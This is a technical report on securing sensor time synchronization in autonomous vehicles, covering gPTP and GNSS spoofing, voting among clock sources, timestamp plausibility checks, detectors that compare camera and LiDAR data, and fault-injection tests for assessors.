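Suppose a compromised switch holds every LiDAR scan for 500 ms and then forwards it. The receiver can detect at most one pause, when the delay begins. After that, it gets ten scans per second with valid tags and numbers in the right order, so neither the strict rule nor a window rejects any of them. Two cars approaching each other, each at 100 km/h, get 28 m closer in 500 ms.

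*An Outline of Security in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) calls this kind of protection weak freshness, because it establishes the order of messages but not their delay. Strong freshness also estimates the delay. The survey describes weak freshness as sufficient for sensor measurements and recommends strong freshness for time synchronization. Weak freshness may be enough for a slowly changing temperature, but a vehicle's fusion computer also needs the age of each scan.

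A correct capture time in each scan would reveal the delay, unless the fusion computer's clock were also 500 ms slow.

An inside attacker who controls the LiDAR can put a false timestamp on a scan and still give it the next counter value, without delaying anything. The receiver needs another source of time to detect the false timestamp.

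## Combining PTP, satellite time and local clocks

A fusion computer can check a sensor's timestamp only if its own clock is right. It has up to three sources of time: the gPTP network, satellite navigation and its own free-running oscillator. Satellite navigation systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Europe's Galileo, broadcast the time from atomic clocks in orbit. The three sources fail in different ways, so comparing them can reveal errors that would be missed with only one.

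| Source | What it provides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| gPTP | Agreement between devices in the vehicle, usually within a microsecond | False grandmaster, compromised switch or delayed messages |
| GNSS | Absolute time, the same for every vehicle | Tunnels, jamming, and false or rebroadcast signals |
| Local clock | Time that needs no network or radio signal | Drift, and software with kernel privileges |

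A GNSS receiver calculates its position and its clock's error together from the arrival times of several satellites' signals. Jamming drowns out the signals and leaves the receiver without a time. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver accepts false signals and keeps reporting a time. Both need only a transmitter within radio range, whereas the attacks on gPTP need access to the vehicle's network or wiring. Nasrullah and Anwar add that someone with physical access could replace the antenna with a device that generates a false signal.

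### When absolute time matters

Pairing camera and LiDAR data needs only agreement between the sensors' clocks, which gPTP can provide without any satellite signal.

Absolute time matters when the vehicle uses data timestamped by an external clock. A GNSS position, for example, comes with satellite time. If the vehicle's clocks are off by one second and the software doesn't allow for it, the vehicle's estimated position is wrong by 28 m at 100 km/h. The same applies to positions sent by other vehicles or roadside sensors. Checking whether certificates have expired also requires absolute time, but an error of a few seconds does little harm there.

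An engineer should prioritize keeping the sensors' clocks in agreement, and correct the absolute time only in ways that preserve it.

### Redundant grandmasters and time domains

Fotouhi and colleagues list three kinds of redundancy that IEEE 1588 proposes:

- Several grandmasters each serve their own time domain, a separate group of PTP clocks and messages that can share cables with other domains. With three or more domains, a device can vote on the time.
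- A device compares PTP with other sources, such as GPS and its local clock.
- A device receives the time over several routes, which is also how Finkenzeller and colleagues detect delays.

Several routes from one grandmaster don't help if that grandmaster is wrong. Fotouhi and colleagues also warn against confusing these methods with IEEE 802.1CB, which sends copies of Ethernet frames over several routes so that a failed link or device doesn't interrupt communication, but doesn't compare clocks.

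IEEE 802.1AS has supported several domains since its 2020 edition, and an amendment, 802.1ASdm, adds hot standby. Two grandmasters run at the same time in separate domains, and devices switch to the second if the first fails. This gives networks with fixed roles a backup grandmaster, which they otherwise lack.

Hot standby is much less useful against a grandmaster that keeps running but sends a false time. A device can detect that the two grandmasters' times differ, but not which one is wrong. If the standby follows the primary to make the changeover smooth, it copies the false time, and the device has no difference to detect.

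### A vote among three sources

With three independent sources, a device can take the median, which is the middle value. Suppose one honest source is 0.1 ms slow, another is 0.2 ms fast, and an attacker controls the third:

| Attacker's source | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms fast | 0.2 ms fast | 16.7 ms fast |
| 50 ms slow | 0.1 ms slow | 16.6 ms slow |
| 0.1 ms fast | 0.1 ms fast | 0.07 ms fast |

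The attacker can move the median only between the two honest values, however large the lie. The attacker can shift the average by any amount, and here its error is more than three times the 5 ms limit from the oncoming-car example.

The times from the honest sources also have to be close together. If one of these sources is a local clock that has drifted by 4 ms, the attacker can push the median almost 4 ms away from the correct time, which uses up most of the limit.

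The vote fails if two of the sources are really one. Many vehicles set the grandmaster from GNSS. If a spoofer makes the satellite time 50 ms fast, the grandmaster follows, and the device compares these values:

| Source | Error |
|---|---|
| GNSS | 50 ms fast |
| Grandmaster, set from GNSS | 50 ms fast |
| Local clock | 0.1 ms slow |
| Median | 50 ms fast |

The two false values outvote the correct clock. The sensors may still agree with each other because they all follow the grandmaster, but a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h would be 1.4 m from where its correctly timed position data puts it.

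An assessor should trace every time source back to its origin and count only the separate origins. A local clock that gPTP keeps correcting doesn't count as a third source. Comparing sources requires a counter that nothing corrects, or a second grandmaster that doesn't take its time from GNSS.

A LiDAR that follows only one time domain can't run the vote, so the grandmaster has to run it before sending out the time. The fusion computer can run a second comparison, which would also detect a compromised grandmaster.

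### MS-PTP: voting when servers lie

In *MS-PTP*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2023) designed a more elaborate vote for networks in which some time servers send false time. In their test of a grandmaster takeover, a device with valid keys shifted another device's clock by seconds. To see the effect on a moving robot, they delayed the sensor data of a small TurtleBot3 by up to two seconds. The robot lost track of its position and hit obstacles.

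In MS-PTP, each device takes the time from n servers and tolerates up to f dishonest ones, provided that n is at least 3f + 1. Tolerating one therefore takes four servers. The device combines their answers as follows:

1. For each measurement, it finds the 2f nearest other measurements and adds up the squared differences. This sum is the measurement's score.
2. It selects the f + 1 measurements with the lowest scores.
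3. It sets its clock using their average.

Suppose three honest servers give offsets of 0, 2 and 3 µs and a dishonest one gives 5,000 µs. With f = 1, the honest measurements score 13, 5 and 10, and the dishonest one scores about 50 million. The device averages the two lowest-scoring measurements, 2 and 3 µs, and gets 2.5 µs.

Shi and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most √2 times the largest standard deviation among the honest measurements, however many servers there are. The bound applies to the average over many rounds, and a few individual results in their simulation fell outside it. The proof assumes that honest measurements vary randomly around the correct value, which isn't true if several servers share the same wrong source. It also assumes that a dishonest server can't change the others' messages, which requires authentication.

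They tested the method with four Raspberry Pi computers as servers and a desktop computer as the client. When one server's time was wrong by seconds, the client's measured offset stayed around 10 µs, about the same as without an attack. A plain average went wrong by seconds. In another test, the dishonest server added a delay of 100 ms, and the team varied the honest sources:

| Honest sources | Mean measured offset | Change in distance, both cars at 100 km/h |
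|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 ms | 2.1 m |
| Three PTP servers | 12.8 µs | 0.7 mm |
| Three NTP servers | 0.97 ms | 5.4 cm |
| Two NTP servers and one GPS server | 0.58 ms | 3.2 cm |

Adding less accurate sources reduced accuracy, but even three NTP servers kept the offset to 1 ms, below the 5 ms limit. A vehicle can therefore use sources that would be far too inaccurate for a network that needs precise time, as long as they are independent.

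For a car, a simple median may be enough. It needs only 2f + 1 servers to tolerate f dishonest ones, so three servers can tolerate one. Shi and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the defence. With four servers, the offset was 15.6 µs for MS-PTP and 15.9 µs for the median, compared with 13.95 µs without an attack. With 28 servers, the offsets were 17.6 and 20.7 µs. These differences don't matter for perception, and few vehicles would have 28 time servers.

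Neither method helps if every time message passes through one compromised switch, because that switch can delay them all. Shi and colleagues recommend placing the servers so that their routes overlap as little as possible. In a car, a sensor with a single cable always has at least one point that all its time messages pass through.

### How Galileo authenticates its data

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) now lets receivers check that navigation data came from Galileo satellites. It uses TESLA, the delayed-key scheme that IEEE 1588-2019 also outlines for PTP. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a satellite sends its navigation data in one 30-second block, the authentication tag in the next and the key in the one after that. The receiver can check the data about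 a minute after receiving it.

A digital signature protects the first key in the TESLA chain. Only some Galileo satellites send tags at any one time, but these tags can also cover data from the others.

As with any use of TESLA, the receiver needs its own roughly correct clock to confirm that the data and tag arrived before the key's release. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) set the limit at 30 seconds, which means the local clock must be accurate to within 15 seconds in either direction. For less accurate clocks, Galileo also sends slow tags whose keys come five minutes later. These need a clock accurate to within 165 seconds.

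While a car is parked, its battery-powered clock can drift past the first limit of 15 seconds. With an error of 20 ppm, this may take less than nine days, while drifting by 165 seconds takes about three months. After being parked for a long time, the car should get the time from an authenticated server before it relies on ordinary tags.

*Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) expects autonomous cars to have continuous access to such a server, but notes that an attacker can delay messages in either direction. The car can limit the resulting error by timing the exchange. If it rejects any answer that takes longer than one second, the error is at most half a second.

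### Why replayed signals still get through

OSNMA authenticates the data the satellites sent but doesn't verify when the signal arrived. A rebroadcast signal contains genuine data with valid tags, but it arrives late and makes the receiver's time wrong. The check against the local clock has a 30-second limit, 6,000 times the 5 ms limit for perception, so it catches only long delays.

Wang and colleagues got a commercial OSNMA receiver to accept replayed signals and report a false position. They used only radio transmissions and, for older recordings, a falsified local clock.

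The guidelines acknowledge that a time calculated from authenticated data is "not itself authenticated". If the receiver sets its local clock from this time, it can no longer use that clock as an independent check on satellite time. The guidelines suggest comparing satellite time with the local clock, watching for sudden changes in signal strength, and comparing the calculated position with odometer and motion sensor readings.

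OSNMA has been operational since 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). New trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph that supports it since December 2025, and timing receivers with OSNMA are on sale. OSNMA helps receivers recognise false data, but it doesn't stop jamming or prevent an attacker from sending false signals. Galileo plans to add authentication for GPS navigation data.

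The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) permits only uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement the service. A carmaker therefore can't base the safety case for its clocks on OSNMA alone.

A second service is meant to authenticate the distance measurements themselves. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) explains that satellites encrypt one of their signals, and receivers later use released OSNMA keys to check what they recorded. Testing began on 3 December 2025, and the final configuration is planned for 2026. The service should make signals harder to forge, but *Time-based GNSS attack detection* (Spanghero and Papadimitratos, 2025) points out that cryptography alone can't fully prevent replays.

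### Tests on timing receivers and vehicles

Minetto, Polidori and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation on the actual robustness of GNSS-based timing distribution*, tested three commercial timing receivers by measuring the pulse each produces every second. The newer receivers were more robust than earlier generations, but rebroadcast signals still affected them. If an attacker records the signals at the victim's location and rebroadcasts them, the receiver's time shifts while its position stays the same, so a vehicle can't rely on a jump in position as its only sign of an attack.

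The test used a tolerance of 32 ns, based on the needs of mobile phone networks. The 5 ms limit for perception is more than 150,000 times larger, so a receiver that fails this test might still be good enough for a vehicle.

Vehicle tests take place at Jammertest, a yearly event in northern Norway that *Jammertest* (2026) describes as the world's largest open test of resistance to GNSS interference. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that OSNMA receivers in its test vehicles distinguished genuine navigation messages from maliciously modified ones. This confirms that the authentication works outdoors against the attack it was designed for, but the report gives no comparable result for replayed signals.

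*The Future of Secure Positioning and Timing* (Siddiqui and Pietilä, 2025) describes the receiver maker u-blox's 2025 results for its own products, from a car with several receivers on one antenna and from a stationary test in which false signals set the time 15 minutes ahead. The company says its receivers rejected false positions and times, including those from rebroadcast signals, while competitors' receivers followed false routes. The improvements to the receiver in the car weren't due for release until early 2026. Strong jamming also triggered spoofing warnings, so a warning doesn't prove that the time is false.

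All these tests stopped at the receiver's output, so none measured how a false satellite time passes through a vehicle's grandmaster clock to its cameras and LiDARs.

### When to distrust a source

Spanghero and Papadimitratos propose that the system use its most accurate time source, normally GNSS, until that source disagrees with another one. The system then switches to the most trusted source, even if that source is less accurate. Clocks inside the device count as trusted, but network time does only if it is cryptographically protected.

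In tests with internet time servers and precise onboard oscillators, the rule detected sudden shifts of 150 µs or more and gradual ones of 30 ns per second or more, without any change to the GNSS receiver. It also detected attacks in which the adversary controlled both the network connection and the satellite signals.

A sudden shift of 150 µs is only 3% of the 5 ms limit, so the method is more than sensitive enough for perception. The gradual shift of 30 ns per second is far smaller than an ordinary vehicle crystal's own drift, so such a crystal couldn't reveal it. At that rate, however, an attacker would need about 46 hours to reach 5 ms. A 1 ppm oscillator could reveal any shift clearly faster than 1 µs per second.

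The rule has two weak points in a vehicle. At a cold start, the local clock may not have a valid time to compare with other sources, so the vehicle needs authenticated network time. The rule also assumes that the device itself is not compromised, so it can't be relied on against an attacker with kernel privileges.

The alarm threshold should grow with the time since the last comparison. A 20 ppm clock can drift by 20 µs in one second and 1.2 ms in one minute, so frequent comparisons allow a much tighter threshold.

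### How long to coast

Once a device has left a source, it runs on its own oscillator. *Space*, a European standard for Galileo timing receivers, includes this holdover mode among the functions it covers. How long the mode can last depends on the error that the vehicle can accept:

coasting time = (allowed error − error at the start) / drift rate

If the starting error is zero and the clocks drift apart at 20 ppm, the formula gives these times:

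| What fails | Example of an allowed error | Coasting time |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS, when the vehicle only fuses its own sensors | 5 ms between sensors | No limit, because the sensors still follow the grandmaster |
| GNSS, when the vehicle exchanges positions with others | 100 ms from absolute time | 83 minutes |
| gPTP at one LiDAR | 1 ms from the other sensors | 50 seconds |

The LiDAR is allowed only 1 ms of clock error because the 5 ms limit also has to cover timestamping delays. Any shift an attacker caused before the alarm counts toward the starting error. With a starting error of 0.1 ms, the LiDAR can run on its local clock for only 45 seconds.

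Losing satellite time in a long tunnel is not a problem for sensor fusion, but the vehicle must respond within a minute when a LiDAR loses gPTP. If it treats both as the same "loss of time" fault, it will either stop unnecessarily or keep using a LiDAR with a drifting clock for too long.

### Rejoining without a jump

A time source that returns after an outage may still be false. Before using it again, the device should compare it with the local clock several times and check that the difference stays within what drift could have caused. A local clock that drifts by up to 20 ppm can be off by up to 72 ms after an hour, so satellite time that returns one second off can't be right unless the local clock has failed. A difference of 60 ms could come from either drift or an attack, and the device needs a third source to tell which.

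Suppose the returning GNSS time is genuine and the grandmaster is 50 ms slow. If the grandmaster corrects its clock in a single jump, a frame captured just before the jump and a scan captured 4 ms later will appear to be 54 ms apart. The fusion computer may reject the pair or match the scan with the wrong frame.

A backward jump is worse because timestamps can repeat or arrive in the wrong order. Devices also react differently, so a camera clock that jumps back at once would differ for a while from an Ouster LiDAR's clock, which only slows down.

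The grandmaster can avoid this by running slightly fast or slow until it reaches the correct time. At 100 ppm, it needs 500 seconds to make up 50 ms, and the correction changes the measured interval between two captures 100 ms apart by only 10 µs.

The receivers must be able to keep up with the grandmaster's correction. If a LiDAR limits its own rate correction to 20 ppm as a defence against delay attacks, it falls behind this grandmaster by up to 80 µs per second and could be 40 ms off by the end of the correction. To avoid this, the grandmaster would have to correct its time more slowly than the LiDAR's limit. At 10 ppm, correcting the same 50 ms takes 83 minutes.

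A vehicle can avoid the problem by keeping satellite time out of the clock that its sensors follow. The grandmaster then runs freely, and a separate time domain or message supplies the difference between vehicle time and absolute time. When GNSS fails, returns or reports a false time, only this difference changes, which does not affect how camera and LiDAR data are paired. Developers have to know which of the two times each timestamp uses.

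### Is redundancy practical in a car?

Fotouhi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that redundant time synchronization didn't yet seem feasible inside vehicles because of its cost and complexity. They also noted that backup clocks might be less accurate than the main one.

The accuracy objection matters little for perception, because a backup clock only has to keep the sensors within a few milliseconds of each other. Even the NTP servers in the MS-PTP test gave errors below 1 ms.

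Voting between grandmasters adds cost and complexity. It needs at least three grandmasters, switches and receivers that support several domains, and cables that don't all pass through one switch. Each domain also needs its own keys and tests. The voting itself takes little computing time. Shi and colleagues measured less than 1 ms per vote on a Raspberry Pi, and network traffic grew in proportion to the number of servers.

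Neither MS-PTP nor PTPsec answers this objection, because both teams tested on small laboratory networks, not in vehicles. Comparing clocks that a car already has is more realistic. A vehicle with a GNSS receiver, a mobile connection and a safety microcontroller has three possible time sources, so one computer can compare them without a second grandmaster. This comparison protects the grandmaster's time but doesn't help a LiDAR whose only cable or switch is under attack.

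## Checking timestamps at the fusion computer and responding to failures

A fusion computer with the correct time can still receive false timestamps from a sensor whose cable, clock or software is under attack. The computer is the last device that can catch them before they affect perception. Pairing only compares timestamps with each other, so the computer has to check every message before it enters the queue.

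### Six checks before pairing

Shahriar and colleagues propose watching for timestamps in the wrong order, irregular spacing and stale counters, and comparing the sensor data with the vehicle's motion. With a tag check and an age check, this makes a sequence of six:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid tag | Forged or altered messages | Replays, delays, and false timestamps from a compromised sensor |
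| 2. Advancing counter | Replayed messages | Delayed messages that stay in order |
| 3. Advancing timestamp | A clock that jumps backwards | Forward jumps and constant offsets |
| 4. Plausible interval | Sudden jumps in either direction | Slow drift, and an offset present from the start |
| 5. Plausible age | Messages held back on the way, and large offsets | Small offsets, old data with a new timestamp, and errors that the fusion computer's clock shares |
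| 6. Agreement with vehicle motion | Old data with a new timestamp, even from all sensors at once | Most errors while the vehicle stands still or moves steadily |

The fusion computer checks the tag first because an attacker without keys could have forged every field that the later checks use. For a LiDAR that authenticates each packet, the first two checks apply to packets and the other four to the finished scan.

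As with counters, the computer should store a timestamp for later comparisons only after checking its age. Otherwise, a single scan stamped five seconds ahead would block the next five seconds of genuine scans.

The interval check works best together with the counter. A LiDAR that makes ten scans per second should advance its timestamp by about 100 ms with each scan. If the timestamp advances by 200 ms and the counter by two, the network has lost a scan. If the counter has advanced by only one, the sensor's clock has probably jumped.

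For the age check, the computer subtracts the timestamp from its own time when the message arrives. A negative result means the timestamp is in the future, which only a clock error or an attack can explain. The normal age depends on the sensor. For example, a scan that takes 100 ms and carries the time of its first point is at least 100 ms old on arrival.

Suppose genuine scans arrive at ages between 105 and 125 ms, and the computer accepts ages between 100 and 130 ms. A scan that is actually 105 ms old would still pass with a timestamp 25 ms too early, an error five times the 5 ms limit from the oncoming-car example. The age check can enforce that limit only if the normal delay varies by less than 5 ms.

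Shahriar and colleagues suggest using motion sensors, odometry and other signals from the CAN bus for the last check, but they haven't tested it. Suppose the vehicle starts turning at 30 degrees per second. The motion sensor registers the turn at once, while a scan 100 ms older than its timestamp shows a direction 3 degrees behind. On a straight road at constant speed, consecutive scans shift by the same distance however old they are, so the check can't detect the delay. The check also needs correct timestamps from the motion sensors, and the USB sensors in the Quebec forest measurements were almost 60 ms late.

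### Checking the fusion computer's own clock

The age check is reliable only if the clock it uses is accurate. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Synchronized Time-Base Manager* (2024) lets a computer use a second hardware clock to monitor how the synchronized time advances, and to continue if the first clock fails. For safety-related uses, the two clocks must be independent. Two counters driven by the same crystal would drift together, so comparing them would not reveal the drift. Many of the detailed rules for this second clock were still drafts in the 2024 release.

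Eclipse S-CORE's *Concept for TimeDaemon* describes an open-source program that checks the time from the PTP software before other programs use it. The program tests whether the time is synchronized, whether it has jumped relative to the local clock, and whether updates have stopped. Applications receive the time with its status, so fusion software can suspend the age check when the status is bad.

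The example configuration needs changing before use. It limits backward jumps to 0.1 ms but sets no limit for forward jumps. It also sets the timeout to 0.1 ms, although the program fetches the time only every 50 ms, so the values are probably placeholders. Eclipse S-CORE requires a quality flag that covers jumps in both directions, but marks it as not relevant to security. An assessor shouldn't accept the flag as protection against attacks without further tests.

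### Comparing images with point clouds

Another kind of detector ignores the timestamps and checks whether the camera image and the LiDAR scan show the same moment. Shahriar and colleagues have built two such detectors, both of which use a neural network to convert camera and LiDAR features into vectors in a shared representation. An image and a scan from the same moment should produce similar vectors.

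The detector in the DejaVu paper compares each of the three latest camera frames with each of the three latest scans, which gives nine similarity values. A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns the boundary around normal examples, then checks whether these values fit normal driving. Shahriar and colleagues trained it on half of the attack-free test data and evaluated it on the other half, to which they had added attacks on both sensors.

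They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal sample. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Attack | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 0.968 | 0.985 |
| Random offsets | 0.918 | 0.881 |

Random offsets are harder to detect because some briefly leave the data aligned, which resembles ordinary jitter. Shahriar and colleagues warn that such a detector may fail in driving situations missing from its training data, or against an attacker who adapts to it.

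Their second detector, AION, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. During training, its network learns to assign a similarity close to 1 to matching images and scans, and a low similarity to all other pairs. The penalty for a wrong match is smaller if the two measurements are close in time, because neighbouring frames look alike.

AION then applies dynamic time warping, a method for matching two sequences that may run at different speeds. It arranges the similarities in a grid, with camera frames along one side and scans along the other, and finds the path from the first pair to the last that has the highest total similarity.

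In a simplified grid of three frames and three scans, data from the same moment has a similarity of 1 and everything else has 0. In normal driving, the path runs along the diagonal and its total is 3. If the LiDAR data is one scan late, each frame matches the scan in the next position, so only two matches remain within the grid and the total falls to 2. AION treats a low total as a sign of an attack.

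Shahriar and colleagues tested AION against seven patterns of misalignment, including frozen frames, jitter and slow drift. Its average AUC was 0.949 for camera attacks and 0.950 for LiDAR attacks. A simpler detector that used only the variance of the intervals between timestamps often scored below 0.8 on KITTI and below 0.7 on nuScenes.

The published average AUC of 0.920 for attacks on both sensors leaves out two attack patterns. When both sensors froze at the same moment, the AUC was 0.127 on KITTI and 0.098 on nuScenes, far worse than guessing. When both ran in reverse order, it was about 0.5. Including these two patterns lowers the average to 0.75.

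The simplified grid suggests why freezing works so well. If both sensors repeat data from one moment, all nine similarities become 1. The path can then detour through five of them for a total of 5, which makes the attack look more normal than ordinary driving. The one-class detector scored well on constant attacks against both sensors, probably because it learns the whole pattern, and nine equally high values are unusual. But a stationary car in a quiet street can produce the same pattern. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding motion sensor or CAN data to tell the two apart.

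AION is fast enough for a vehicle. Each check took 3.26 ms on an older graphics card, the RTX 2080 Ti, and AION can run alongside the perception model. On the team's automotive Ethernet testbed, AION's alarm score rose when an attacker shifted a clock and fell after the attack.

All the attacks in the dataset tests shifted data by whole frames, which are 100 ms each in KITTI. The tests don't show that either detector could find an error near 5 ms, so content-based detection can't replace accurate timestamps.

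### Why a high AUC can still mean many false alarms

The AUC averages over every alarm threshold, including thresholds that would raise far too many false alarms for a vehicle. On nuScenes, AION's AUC for frozen LiDAR data was 0.978. But with a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 1%, AION detected only 49% of the affected windows, which are short groups of samples that it evaluates together. It detected between 25% and 49% of affected windows for the other single-sensor attacks in that dataset.

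Even a false alarm rate of 1% is high when a detector runs ten times per second. Suppose a vehicle drives for 1,000 hours and suffers one attack that lasts 10 seconds. The detector catches half of the attacked windows and raises a false alarm in 1% of the normal ones:

| | Windows checked | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 36,000,000 | 360,000 |
| Attack | 100 | 50 |

The vehicle gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and only about one alarm in 7,200 is genuine. Even if the detector raised a thousandth as many false alarms, they would still outnumber the genuine ones by about seven to one.

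Requiring several alarms in a row before responding reduces false responses. If the windows were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in 28 hours, and the detector would take 1.4 seconds on average to confirm an attack. In practice, neighbouring windows show nearly the same scene, so false alarms cluster and three in a row would occur more often. During the 1.4-second delay, a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 39 m.

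A single alarm from such a detector can't justify braking. The computer can respond by tightening its other checks, or it can weigh the alarm together with other evidence, such as a suspicious interval or a bad clock status.

### Responding to late or doubtful data

The right response depends on whether the data is only late or its timestamp is false, and on how long the problem lasts.

| Response | When it fits | Drawback |
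|---|---|---|
| Drop the frame | A single failed check | Perception has a gap, so the tracker must predict |
| Fuse with allowance for delay | Late data with trustworthy timestamps | Fails if the timestamp is false |
| Use one sensor | Repeated failures from the other sensor | Loses information, especially without LiDAR |
| Slow down | Reduced or uncertain perception | Can disrupt traffic and doesn't correct the error |
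| Stop | Not enough reliable data to continue | Dangerous if the vehicle stops abruptly or in a bad place |

Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, studied late sensor data at the robotaxi company Zoox. The cameras and LiDARs had synchronized clocks and coordinated capture, but in a 30-minute log from a busy scene, data from one or the other sometimes reached the detector a frame late. Skipping perception when this happens passes the delay on to later software, and doesn't work if a sensor's data stays late for long.

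They instead gave the model the time difference between each LiDAR or radar point and the camera image. They also added late data to the training set, at a ratio of only 1.25% to the normal data. The table gives F1 scores in percent:

| Test | Cyclists | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data on time, normal training | 32.1 | 52.8 | 28.2 |
| Camera 100 ms late, normal training | 14.1 | 36.6 | 6.3 |
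| Camera 100 ms late, training with late data | 32.1 | 52.1 | 26.8 |
| No camera data, normal training | 30.9 | 52.9 | 30.1 |

Both models received the time differences, so this information alone didn't prevent the losses. The model had to see late data in training to learn how to use the time differences. But too much late data, at a ratio of around 20%, lowered the scores even for punctual data.

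Leaving out the camera worked about as well as using the late image, because the training had also prepared the model for missing sensors. Without the camera, the model made fewer false car detections but found 69.6% of cars instead of 73.7%. Leaving out the LiDAR was much worse. Fan and colleagues recommend using data that is up to, for example, 150 ms late and dropping anything later. They give no detailed results for late LiDAR data, which usually does more damage than a late camera image.

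The 5 ms limit on timestamp errors applies alongside this threshold. Delay-tolerant fusion suits data that passes the tag and clock checks but arrives late, but nobody has shown that it protects against false timestamps.

If confidence in the fused result is low, Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the vehicle slow down, leave more space or reduce its level of automation. At 30 km/h, a 100 ms timestamp error shifts the measured position of a parked car by only 0.8 m. Slowing down helps less with oncoming traffic, but it also gives the vehicle more time to find a safe place to stop if the second sensor fails.

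### How strict rejection can help an attacker

An attacker may achieve their goal by making the vehicle switch off its LiDAR, without deceiving perception. If the fusion computer disables a sensor after three invalid messages, an attacker without keys can disable a working LiDAR by sending three forged messages.

The computer should discard each invalid message, but decide whether a sensor has failed based on how long ago its last valid message arrived. Forged messages then do no harm as long as genuine ones still arrive. An attacker who can block or delay the genuine messages can still deprive the vehicle of the sensor's data, as cutting the cable would, but the vehicle detects the loss and can respond.

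Forged messages can also use up computing time. In AUTOSAR's R25-11 release, the limit on retries for a busy cryptographic unit also applies to receivers of clock messages. A flood of forged messages could therefore make a receiver lose genuine ones, so the switch should limit how many messages each port can send.

A local failure can also spread through the network. Under a draft rule in the same release, a device that relays the time stops relaying it if it has received none for a set holdover period. This avoids sudden jumps later, but an attacker who blocks one cable can stop time from reaching every device behind it.

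Shah and Kumaraswamy describe a milder signal, a flag in the clock message that shows receivers when the time doesn't come from a secure source. Sensors can keep using that time to stay synchronized with each other, while the fusion computer stops relying on it for comparisons with outside data.

The fusion computer also needs a rule for when to use a rejected sensor again. If one valid message restored full trust, an attacker could make the vehicle switch repeatedly between fusion and a single sensor. The computer can instead require several valid scans in a row, for example ten, which take one second.

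### What an assessor should ask to see

The assessor can begin with the vehicle's security events, the reports that its software sends to the intrusion detection system. AUTOSAR's *Technical Report on Security Events Specification* (2025) lists these for time messages on Ethernet and for data protected by SecOC:

| Event number | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 44 | The tag check on a SecOC message failed |
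| 45 | The receiver couldn't get a freshness value for a SecOC message, possibly because of a replay |
| 73 | The sender couldn't create a tag for a clock message |
| 74 | The tag check on a clock message failed |
| 75 | No freshness value was available for a clock message |
| 76 | Sync and Follow_Up didn't arrive in the right order and in time |

A receiver reports event 74 when a tag is wrong, but also when the cryptographic unit takes too long. If it detects a second grandmaster, it records an ordinary software error instead of sending a security event. None of the events in the table covers implausible sensor intervals or ages, so the carmaker has to define its own events for these.

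A SecOC event includes only the number that identifies the kind of message, whereas a firewall event can include the first 54 bytes of the blocked packet. For timestamp failures, the vehicle should add the sensor's counter, its timestamp, the arrival time and the clock status to the event. For clock messages, AUTOSAR's optional time validation has the sender and receiver each record the sequence number, the times and the correction value, so an investigator can compare the two records to find where an error began.

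AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager* (2024) introduced severity levels for events and dropped the draft status of event storage. Events can still get lost, and event numbers 46 to 49 and 87 indicate full buffers, exceeded traffic limits and failed transmissions. An attacker could trigger many harmless failures to hide an important one, so the assessor should check that the log keeps the first event of each kind. A copy on a separate computer protects the record if the fusion computer is compromised.

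Logs from normal drives don't show whether the defences work. For that, the supplier has to inject faults on a test bench, one for each measure:

| Measure | Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | A changed timestamp in an authenticated message | The receiver rejects the message and logs the failure |
| Counter | An unaltered copy of an earlier message | The receiver rejects the copy and accepts the next genuine message |
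| Timestamp order and interval | A sensor clock that jumps forwards, then back | The computer reports both jumps and later accepts the sensor again |
| Age | Genuine scans that arrive 500 ms late | The computer detects the delay from the first late scan |
| Vehicle motion | Old scans with valid tags and current timestamps during a turn | The computer reports the mismatch |
| Fallback | Loss of one sensor | The vehicle changes mode within the specified time |
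| Logging | A flood of invalid messages | Genuine data still gets through, and the log records any lost events |

Each fault has to reach the measure it is meant to test. For example, a replay with a changed timestamp fails the tag check, so it does not test the counter. The assessor should also check what the vehicle does after each alarm, because the false pair can still reach the perception model even when the log entry is correct.

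Shahriar and colleagues publicly released AION with the settings for all seven misalignment patterns, and *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) comes with public code for a test tool called FADE. An engineer would have to confirm that FADE covers the relevant timing faults.

The supplier should also run all the checks during ordinary driving, including cold starts, tunnels and heavy network traffic, and report the number of false alarms per hour. A short drive is weak evidence, because one hour without a false alarm is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three per hour.
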